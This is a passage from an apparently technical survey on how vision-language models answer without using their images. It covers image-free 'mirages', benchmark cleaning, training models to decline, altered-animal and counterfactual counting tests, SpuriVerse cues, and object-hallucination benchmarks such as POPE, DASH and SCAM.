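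The way the questions were written can probably explain how models answer them without the image. For *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the questions and their four options from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. A model trained on 100,000 of these questions can learn how GPT-4o tends to phrase right and wrong options. More than a third of the questions are about findings that are absent. In an early sample, 10.8% of questions had more than one valid answer, most often among those about absent findings, and Pal and colleagues then revised their procedure.

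The human comparison is also limited. Pal and colleagues tested three radiology residents, still in training, on 200 cases, and the best scored 77.3%. The residents presumably had no chance to learn GPT-4o's habits from thousands of examples. Like any blind model's score, the result doesn't show whether VLMs that are given images base their answers on them.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs use the X-ray to answer yes/no questions about findings. They replaced each X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its originally correct answers when the replacement reversed the correct answer, and 22% when it didn't. The gap of about 31 points is evidence that the model uses the image, although it should have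 changed all of these answers in the first case and none in the second.

Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B had gaps of 23 and 30 points. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often in both cases, and LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question.

A text-only medical model scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than Mistral Small 4 and LLaVA-Med-7B. But on questions that needed the image, the best VLM beat it by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. When Lotfinia and colleagues attached no image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, so not all models produce mirages in this situation.

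### B-Clean: removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing benchmarks. Each model first answers every question without the image. B-Clean removes any question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and the share of questions B-Clean would have removed if all three had guessed at random.

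| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Removed (%) | Removed by three random guessers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77 | 49 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74 | 49 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75 | 58 |

A random guesser gets a four-option question wrong with probability 3/4. Three independent guessers all get it wrong with probability (3/4)³, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove the other 58% of questions. Ten guessers would remove 94%, even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Most of the reduction in the table could therefore be due to luck. B-Clean could reduce this problem by asking each question several times, with the options in a different order, and removing it only if a model does reliably better than chance.

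Accuracy fell further than lucky guessing can explain. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on all of MicroVQA and 15.4% on the questions left after the removal. If the removed questions had been answered by random guessing, they would be about as hard as the rest. Even if GPT-5.1 repeated its lucky guesses when it had the image, removing those questions would lower its score by only about ten points. The published figures imply that, with images, GPT-5.1 answered about 75% of the removed questions correctly.

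This doesn't mean it ignored the images. More than 600 of the MicroVQA questions ask for a hypothesis or an experiment, and a model that knows more biology will do better on them with or without a picture. The remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing, but with only 240 questions this could be due to chance. It could also be due to how the questions were selected. A model that gave identical answers with and without images would score zero after B-Clean, because B-Clean would have removed every question it answered correctly.

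The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only between models that were nearly tied after cleaning. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models switched order, from 0.4 points apart before cleaning to 2.0 points apart afterwards. Asadi and colleagues warn that cleaned scores can be compared only between the models used in the cleaning.

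### Video questions and harder tests

In some newer benchmarks, the text contains few clues to the answers. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) contains questions about long first-person videos. A text-only language model, Qwen3-8B, scored 23.8% on 1,017 of its four-option questions, slightly below chance. A larger model might score higher from the text alone.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-6-astra, on 522 visual reasoning tasks. The model scored 53.6% with the visual material and 6.6% without it. In three attempts at each task without the material, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time, as expected from guessing. It still produced mirages. For example, when asked whether a musician could reach the conductor without standing up, it replied that the conductor was too far away. Good benchmark design can therefore keep image-free scores low even when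 a model invents visual details.

Text options can also make video questions easier. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and asked what happened before or after a certain action. The answer options were sequences of frames instead of text descriptions. The wrong options were a reversed copy of the correct sequence, a scrambled sequence and a sequence from the wrong side of the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was over 40 points lower than with text options, and more than half of the models scored below chance.

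The lower score has at least two possible causes. With text options, a model may use clues in the wording. With frame options, it must also notice whether a sequence runs backwards, which a written description may not test. Chakraborty and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. Ten people answered some of the questions, which confirmed that the questions can be solved.

### How training leaves room for mirages

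Ahmed and colleagues, writing in October 2026, trace mirages to two features of ordinary training. The first is that a model may lose little by ignoring the image. Here Q is again the question and V the image, and A is the correct answer. Training lowers the model's loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to A. The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both question and image are known. For a model that uses only the question, it is H(A | Q). The difference is the conditional mutual information,

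I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

which measures how much the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose a training set asks "What colour is the banana?" 100 times. The banana is yellow in 90 of the images and green in ten, and every image is clear. A model that uses the image can be certain of each answer, so H(A | Q, V) is zero. The best model that ignores it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Its average loss is

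−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33,

so I(A; V | Q) is 0.33. If half of the bananas were green, ignoring the image would cost 0.69. If only one in 100 were green, it would cost 0.06, and training would do little to make the model look.

Even if ignoring the image raises the loss only slightly, enough training should in principle teach the model to use it. The formula does not predict how far real training gets. Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a model that ignores the image cannot be the best solution when training compares right and wrong images, but the ordinary loss already rules this out if the image adds any information. By their bound, an unweighted comparison adds an incentive of at most I(A; V | Q), which is also small when the text nearly determines the answer. Their experiments used a different comparison from the one in the proof.

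The second feature is that the training data contain no examples with a missing image, so the model never learns how to respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. In the banana example, it would say "yellow" with a probability of 0.9. Medical images often enter collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the invented diseases. If this hypothesis is right, a model that uses every image perfectly could still produce mirages when the image is missing, so a high rate on Phantom-0 doesn't show that a model ignores images it receives.

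Ye and colleagues provide evidence for the first feature. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, and tested it with real images. Its accuracy rose by 23.8 points after training with the real images, and by 12.5 points after training with a plain grey picture in place of every image. For a 7-billion-parameter version, training with grey pictures produced 78% of the gain from training with real images.

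They then made plots with questions that can't be answered from the text alone, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Training on these raised the larger model's accuracy on crowded new plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In shorter runs, training with grey pictures produced almost none of the gain. Their reward differs from the loss in the formula, but the result fits the same explanation, that models learn to use the image when they can't succeed without it.

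In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model works out the answer from the text and another in which it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same response with and without the image. On VQA-RAD, simple classifiers that used the internal activations of two open models identified these answers 72% to 75% of the time, while classifiers that used only the text of the response did so 59% to 62% of the time.

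The internal activations therefore contain some information about whether an answer will change without the image, but this doesn't show that the model imagines a picture. The labels are imperfect because an answer based on the image counts as a mirage if the model would have guessed the same answer without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two kinds as a hypothesis.

### Teaching models to decline, and the cost

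If mirages occur because training never includes questions with missing images, adding such examples should help. Ahmed and colleagues do this in TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). They pair each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same general kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. They train the model to answer when it has the right image and to decline otherwise. Before this, they train the connector between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with their images.

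They applied TIDE to ten open models, repeating some with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. They tested each on 1,000 new questions, again with four images per question. Here, treating a wrong image as the right one also counts as a mirage. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell in every run, from a range of 45–88% before training to 3–18% after. Both ranges are probably too high, because people agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts. On MMStar, which was not part of the training, TIDE lowered the rate from 38% to 5% without reducing accuracy.

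The next table shows which examples mattered. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, without the first stage.

| Training examples | Mirage, blank image (%) | Mirage, wrong image of same kind (%) | Mirage, wrong image of other kind (%) | Right images declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
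| Right and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and both wrong kinds | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

More training only on questions paired with the right image made mirages much more common, as one would expect if the model had learned that every question has an answer. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about the right image did not teach it to decline when the image was blank or wrong.

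The first stage seems to contribute little. The four kinds of example alone brought the overall mirage rate down to 6.1%, and the full method reached 6.0% in one run on the same questions. The first stage made mirages more common when used alone, without a filter to reject bad images.

The main drawback is that trained models also decline right images. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25% of them, with an average of 14.8%, compared with 2.6% before training. A run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44% of right images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

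Whether TIDE is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 requests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B arrive with a blank image. On average, TIDE would prevent about seven mirages, but the model would also refuse about 121 more of the 990 requests that have the right image. If the ten requests instead had wrong images of the same kind as the right ones, TIDE would prevent only about one mirage, with the same number of extra refusals. A simple program can detect a blank image without retraining the model, so TIDE would be most needed for wrong images, where it prevents fewer mirages.

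Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the model less likely to decline. In one run, this cut the share of questions it declined when given the right image from 29% to 10%, but raised the mirage rate from 6% to 10%. Instructing the original model to decline when the image doesn't support the question gave a mirage rate of 7%, but the model then declined 38% of questions with the right image. Learning to decline also did not make Qwen2.5-VL-7B better at using the images it was given. Its accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the image, stayed at about 56%.

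Real images can also be damaged without being blank or wrong, which makes it harder to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma on medical images with increasing blur or noise. At the level of damage where the benchmark defines the evidence as lost, the model still answered 16% to 100% of the questions it had originally got right. It almost never declined on the skin images, and about 64% of its answers there were wrong. On VQA-RAD, it answered about 85% of the questions, but only 17% to 20% of all its replies were wrong answers, so some of the damaged images may still have been usable.

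## Altered animals and SpuriVerse: images that contradict expectation

"Four" is nearly always the right answer when a question asks how many legs the dog in a photograph has, so a VLM can answer correctly without counting. Experimenters can test whether it counts by showing it a dog with five legs. Unlike VQA-CP, this kind of counterfactual image works on any model biased toward the usual answer, whatever its training data.

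Two tests from 2025 use images that contradict expectation. One alters familiar subjects such as animals and logos, and the other, SpuriVerse, uses everyday scenes in which one detail suggests a wrong answer.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They discarded poor results by hand, leaving 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed each animal at three resolutions and asked two neutral questions, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

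Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered 2.1% of these questions correctly on average. GPT-4.1 did best, with 9.5%, while Gemini and Sonnet got every question wrong. The models gave the animal's usual number in 94.1% of all answers, which accounts for about 96% of their errors. All five scored 100% on unaltered images, but this check used only 66 images across six kinds of subject.

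The extra legs are fairly easy to see. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds and chose from a list of answers scored 93.8%. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they scored 50% and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so people also fall back on expectation when they have very little time to look. Moondream-2B, a very small VLM that marks each object with a point and counts the points, scored 74.4%.

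The full benchmark also covers logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The five models averaged 17.1% over the seven subjects. Asking them to double-check their answers raised this to 19.8%, and telling them to rely only on what is visible raised it to 18.9%. Tripling the resolution added 2.9 points. Removing the background brought the average to 38.1%, though for flags and boards it sometimes changed the design substantially.

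Vo and colleagues argue that the models detect the extra leg but their prior knowledge overrides it. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a small VLM's image encoder, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The complete VLM answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged mammals. This is good evidence that the encoder's output differs between the two kinds of image, but the classifier had thousands of labelled examples and may have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the leg. When the five large models were given the original and altered animals side by side, they reported different leg counts in only 11.8% of cases. Either strong expectations or poor visual perception could explain that result.

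*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses worked examples to separate these explanations. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, the experimenter shows the model other animals with their correct leg counts, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot. If the model then gets the peacock right, it could already count legs. Vo and colleagues had tried a similar method with one ordinary and one altered animal as examples. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and o4-mini's responses sometimes contradicted the example labels.

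GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% when the prompt also stated that the labels were reliable and hinted that the animal had an unusual number of legs. That score is harder to interpret because the hint rules out the usual answer. A model can then answer "five" without counting, much as a program could score well on VQA-CP by inverting the usual answers.

### CounterCount: newer models and other parts

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested newer models on a wider range of changes. They made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of one part, such as a giraffe with one head or five, or a car with four wheels or six. Each question offers the correct number, the usual number and two others. (For the ordinary image, the correct number is the usual one.)

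The 16 models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. People scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones, but these figures come from majority votes among 25 people per image, which hide individual mistakes.

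When the models answered wrongly on altered images, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Expectation therefore still affects recent models, but some errors come from difficulty with counting. Accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The models were also misled more by missing parts than by extra ones, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

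The 2.1% and 49.5% scores come from tests with different parts, questions and models, so the rise between them does not measure a year of progress. GPT-5 scored only 4.8% on the original altered animals but 84.7% on the chess pieces. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise the earlier benchmark for changing a narrow set of features and for including large counts and geometric shapes, which make it hard to tell whether a model fails because of its expectations or because of the limits of its perception.

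They also tried several ways of making models look more carefully:

| Change | Models | Gain on altered images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 |

The last gain is an upper estimate, because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone is enough to prompt the usual number. All four gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images. However, the four models that reasoned before answering were all open models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 had reasoning switched off in the main results, which may understate what these two models can do.

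### SpuriVerse: misleading cues in everyday scenes

Five-legged dogs are rare, but people do carry umbrellas in sunshine. A model that has learned to associate umbrellas with rain may answer "rainy" even if the picture shows a clear sky. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for such misleading associations in the mistakes of a strong model.

SpuriVerse draws on GPT-4o's errors on four existing benchmarks, where the model got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. GPT-4o itself then flagged 1,717 of these errors as ones that a misleading cue could explain. Human reviewers accepted 194 of those and corrected the description of the cue where necessary.

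To check that the cue caused the error, they generated two sets of ten images for each question. In the umbrella example, both sets show sunny weather, but only one includes an umbrella. They kept a question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it. This left 124 associations, each with its original photograph and ten generated images containing the cue.

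The check is weaker than it sounds, because with ten images per set, a 30-point difference is only three images. If a cue had no effect and each model got each image right with probability 1/2, a given model would pass the threshold 13% of the time, and at least one of three would pass about 35% of the time. The candidates' actual pass rate was 64%, so many of the associations are probably real, but some may have passed by chance.

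| Model | Original photographs (%) | Generated images with the cue (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Random guessing scores 40.7% because many questions have fewer than four options. All 15 models in the study scored below this on the original photographs. A model that merely failed to understand the pictures would score near chance, so something in these questions must lead models to wrong options.

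GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the original photographs, which Yang and colleagues chose because GPT-4o had answered questions about them incorrectly. The low score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is more easily misled than the other models. On the generated images, which are new pictures, it had the third-highest score of the 15 models.

The generated images avoid most of this selection effect, but some remains because three models, including GPT-4o, helped decide which associations to keep. The results are more reliable for models that took no part in the selection, such as o4-mini, which scored 51.5% on the generated images and 82.0% on ordinary questions. However, these two scores come from different questions. An ideal comparison would ask o4-mini the same question about matching images with and without the umbrella. Yang and colleagues made such images for the selection step, but their main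 results compare the misleading images with ordinary questions.

### Fine-tuning: looking harder, or rejecting the obvious answer?

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on some of the associations and tested them on others. The test used a fifth of the 124, or about 25, so each original photograph is worth about four points in a single run. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training examples | Original photographs (%) | Generated images with the cue (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
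|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 41.9 | 81.2 |
| Original photographs | 45.6 | 45.1 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with the cue | 78.4 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 38.2 | 79.8 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 64.6 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images with misleading cues raised accuracy on unseen associations from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training on ordinary questions did not help, so practice with multiple-choice questions alone cannot explain the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general ability to ignore a dominant cue and attend to the whole scene. The model also lost 14 points on ordinary questions, which they attribute to it no longer using shortcuts that usually work.

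In every training example with a cue, the answer that the cue suggests is wrong. A model could instead learn to identify the answer that looks obvious and choose a different one, without examining the rest of the picture more carefully.

This habit could produce a score close to the one observed. A chance score of 40.7% is what one would get if, for example, 63% of the questions had two options and the rest had four. If a model always ruled out the misleading option and guessed among the others, it would get all of the two-option questions right and a third of the four-option ones. Its score would be

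0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 1/3 = 0.75,

or 75%, compared with the 78.4% that the fine-tuned model achieved.

The order of the answer options may also have helped. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B is correct for more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. Unless the options were shuffled before fine-tuning, a model could gain a lot by learning to prefer B. The benchmark is still hard with the options shuffled, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5% without fine-tuning.

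The fine-tuned model can't be rejecting the obvious answer every time, because it would do much worse than 67.2% on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. But it might reject the obvious answer only when it detects a strong cue, or only some of the time. I think the published results are compatible with a mixture of better attention and this kind of selective rejection.

A better test would add pictures in which the cue is present and the obvious answer is correct. In the umbrella example, it would show people with umbrellas in both rain and sun. A model that relies on the weather would get both right. One that relies on the umbrella would answer "rainy" both times, and one that has learned to reject the obvious answer would answer "sunny" both times. The generated images can't distinguish a model that relies on the weather from one that rejects the obvious answer,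 because the correct answer is "sunny" with or without the umbrella. The test should also shuffle the answer options and use associations that were not part of the training.

CounterCount's pairs allow such a check. Warning the models about altered images raised accuracy on the altered pictures but had little effect on the ordinary ones, so the models did not simply start to reject usual numbers. Yang and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to describe features that might mislead it and then answer without relying on them. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the original photographs from 37.9% to 51.6%, a smaller gain than from fine-tuning, but accuracy on ordinary questions also rose, from 70.2% to 72.2%.

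### When expectation is a fair guide

Some questions require a model to rely on expectation instead of the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models with pictures of recoloured objects, asking either what colour the pictured object is or what colour such objects usually are. For a blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red", so a model that always answered from the image would get the second question wrong.

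Expectation also helps when the visual evidence is weak. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. Hydrants are more likely on streets, so it is reasonable to consider the setting when a red object by the kerb is small or blurred. However, the model is also more likely to report a hydrant that isn't there when the scene is a street.

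How far to trust an expectation depends on how rare the exceptions are and how often the model misperceives. Let r be the share of dog photographs that show five legs, and e the share of ordinary dog photographs in which the model wrongly detects a fifth leg. If the model never misses a real fifth leg, the probability that a detected one is real is

r / (r + e(1 − r)).

If r is 1 in 10,000 and e is 1 in 100, the probability is only about 1%, so the model should answer "four" even though the image appears to show five. If e falls to 1 in 100,000, the probability rises to 91%, and the model should answer "five".

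This partly justifies the models' errors in the altered-animal test. In ordinary use, a VLM with unreliable vision would make more mistakes if it reported every extra leg it seemed to see. But this justification weakens as vision improves, and people already make very few such mistakes with these pictures. It also fails when the question is meant to find exceptions, as when a factory checks for missing screws or a buyer checks a logo for signs of forgery. In those cases exceptions are more common, and missing one is worse than a false alarm. When the expectation and the image conflict and neither is clearly more reliable, a useful answer would mention the conflict.

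### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering has mixed effects. On the original SpuriVerse photographs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 25.0%, left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's at 37.9% and lowered Llama-3.2-11B's from 35.5% to 33.1%. Using the shuffled questions, Ye and colleagues found a gain of 9.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a loss of 0.9 for Llama.

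In Vo and colleagues' altered-image tests, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. Longer reasoning may not have caused the drop, since models may reason longest about the images that are hardest for them. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge images, its accuracy was steadily higher the longer it worked, but it used these tools on only about 30% of the questions.

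Reasoning can also give irrelevant content more influence. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when true but irrelevant content appeared in an image. To check whether the reasoning models were more fragile in general, the team applied blur, noise and similar damage to the same 506 images. On average, the reasoning models kept about the same share of their correct answers on the damaged images as the models they were built from, but a share 5.9 percentage points lower on the images with irrelevant content. The difference therefore seems to come from how the models select evidence rather than how accurately they recognize what is in the image.

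The models' written answers also suggest that irrelevant content distracts them. GPT-5 mentioned this content in 53% of its wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones. This correlation doesn't show that the content caused the errors, since a model that can't find the answer may start to discuss everything in the picture. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points of accuracy, while the older GPT-4o lost 7.5, so a model with stronger reasoning is not always easier to distract.

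The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. Ye and colleagues built a system called VISTA in which a language model with no access to the image sends simple questions to a VLM. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested on its own with a question about whether some men were assembling part of a building, it answered yes, citing the scaffolding and the men's clothing. In VISTA, the language model sent a question about what the men were doing and correctly concluded that they were not assembling anything. The VLM answers each simple question without receiving the original one, so it has less opportunity to guess the expected answer.

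VISTA, whose language model was trained on 641 questions from outside SpuriVerse, scored 53.8% on the shuffled SpuriVerse questions, 16 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. On ordinary questions from SeedBench, it scored 76.4%, compared with 75.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fine-tuning produced a larger gain, but VISTA's is better evidence that a system can learn to check the picture, because VISTA could not have learned from SpuriVerse that the obvious answer is wrong.

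## Hallucinated objects and the choice of a model for a new setting

A photograph of an office desk usually shows a keyboard, a screen and a mouse. If the mouse is missing, a VLM may report one anyway, an error called object hallucination. Unlike a mirage, this error occurs when the model has received the image. As in SpuriVerse, something in the image often suggests the wrong answer. Object hallucination does most harm when people use a model to find out what is missing, for example to check inspection photographs for missing safety equipment.

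Some models are much easier to mislead in this way than others, and a good score on ordinary questions doesn't show which ones. Shift-Reliance Alignment (SRA), a method from October 2026, is designed to predict which model will make the fewest errors in a new setting before any of them is run there.

### POPE: yes/no questions about absent objects

In early tests, researchers asked a model to describe a photograph and counted the objects in the description that weren't in the photograph. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the result depended heavily on the wording of the request. When they asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 33% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", 63% of its descriptions did, and these were about 40% longer than the captions.

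They therefore switched to questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked every object from 80 categories. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

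- **Random** takes any objects that are not in the photograph.
- **Popular** takes the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial** takes the objects that most often appear beside those in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a keyboard.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, scored 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Models hallucinate more often when the object is common or fits the scene.

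The next table gives results for the adversarial version. The share of absent objects that each model correctly rejected can be calculated from its accuracy and its score on present objects.

| Model | Present objects recognised (%) | Absent objects rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA | 99.9 | 1.7 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
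| MiniGPT-4 | 83.3 | 49.9 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 93.3 | 55.4 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

MultiModal-GPT said "yes" to everything. POPE's main measure, F1, hides this, because it combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of present objects that the model recognises):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Tossing a coin would give an F1 of 0.5, and always answering "no" would give zero, although all three strategies have an accuracy of 50%. POPE therefore also reports the share of "yes" answers. As Vo explains in his survey, a balanced share shows that a model is neither reporting objects everywhere nor avoiding mistakes by always answering "no".

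POPE's labels are also unreliable. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-examined all 500 photographs. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% were about an object that wasn't there, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The wrong "yes" labels raise the scores of models that readily answer "yes". Of 17 models, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 with the original labels but the tenth highest with the corrected ones.

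These labeling errors matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026), which tests a faster way to run VLMs that zoom in on parts of an image, examined 234 answers that the original labels marked as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

Models that score well on POPE can still hallucinate objects. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a huge collection of web images for pictures that make VLMs report absent objects. They generated images that led a model to answer "yes" when asked about an object that an object detector didn't find, and then looked for similar real pictures. Some results were hard to foresee, such as photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard.

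The benchmark DASH-B contains 1,341 pictures that fooled two further models and that people checked. PaliGemma2-3B correctly rejected 97.3% of absent objects on POPE but only 40.9% on these pictures. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 95.8% to 60.1%. Because the pictures were selected for fooling models, these figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

### Scenes and written words as cues

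Hosseini and colleagues measured how an object's surroundings affect whether a model reports it, by comparing photographs in which a typical companion of the object was clearly visible with others in which it was not. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects in 11.2% of cases with the companion and 1.4% without it. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did so in 6.8% and 0.3% of cases. When the object was present, GPT-4o-mini recognised it in 88.0% of cases with the companion and 67.6% without it.

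These gaps are probably overestimates, because for each object the team reported the companion with the biggest effect. The two groups of photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the object's size.

Naming the strongest cue in the prompt helped little. Llama-3.2's hallucination rate with the cue present fell only from 11.0% to 10.3%. Qwen2-VL's fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition of objects that were in the image then depended slightly more on the cue.

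Written words can mislead a model too. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 objects next to a handwritten sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing in the note's colour, then asked models to choose between the object and the word.

| Model | Clean copy (%) | With the written word (%) |
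|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

These models score almost the same on the clean copies, but their scores differ by up to 57 points when the notes are added. Larger models are usually less affected by the notes, though Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version. The mistake is easy to make in this test because the written word is the only wrong option.

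### Shift-Reliance Alignment: predicting errors from reliance

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use edited images to measure how much a model relies on each cue. They start from 100 labelled photographs, which they call source images. To measure reliance on the scene, they erase an object, such as the mouse on a desk, and fill the gap with background. They then ask whether the image contains a mouse. As a control, they ask about an absent object that has nothing to do with the scene, such as a giraffe, using the same edited image. The model's reliance on the cue is

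R = (error when the cue misleads) − (error under the control).

If a model wrongly answers "yes" for the mouse 35% of the time and for the giraffe, the control, 5% of the time, its reliance on the scene is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the control rate keeps a general tendency to answer "yes" from counting as reliance. The test for reliance on text adds a sentence that denies a visible object, and its control adds one that agrees with the image.

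The control can't remove every side effect of editing. An erased mouse may leave a shadow, and an object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 images. Excluding those images lowered the average reliance from 27 to 23 points but left the order of the models almost unchanged.

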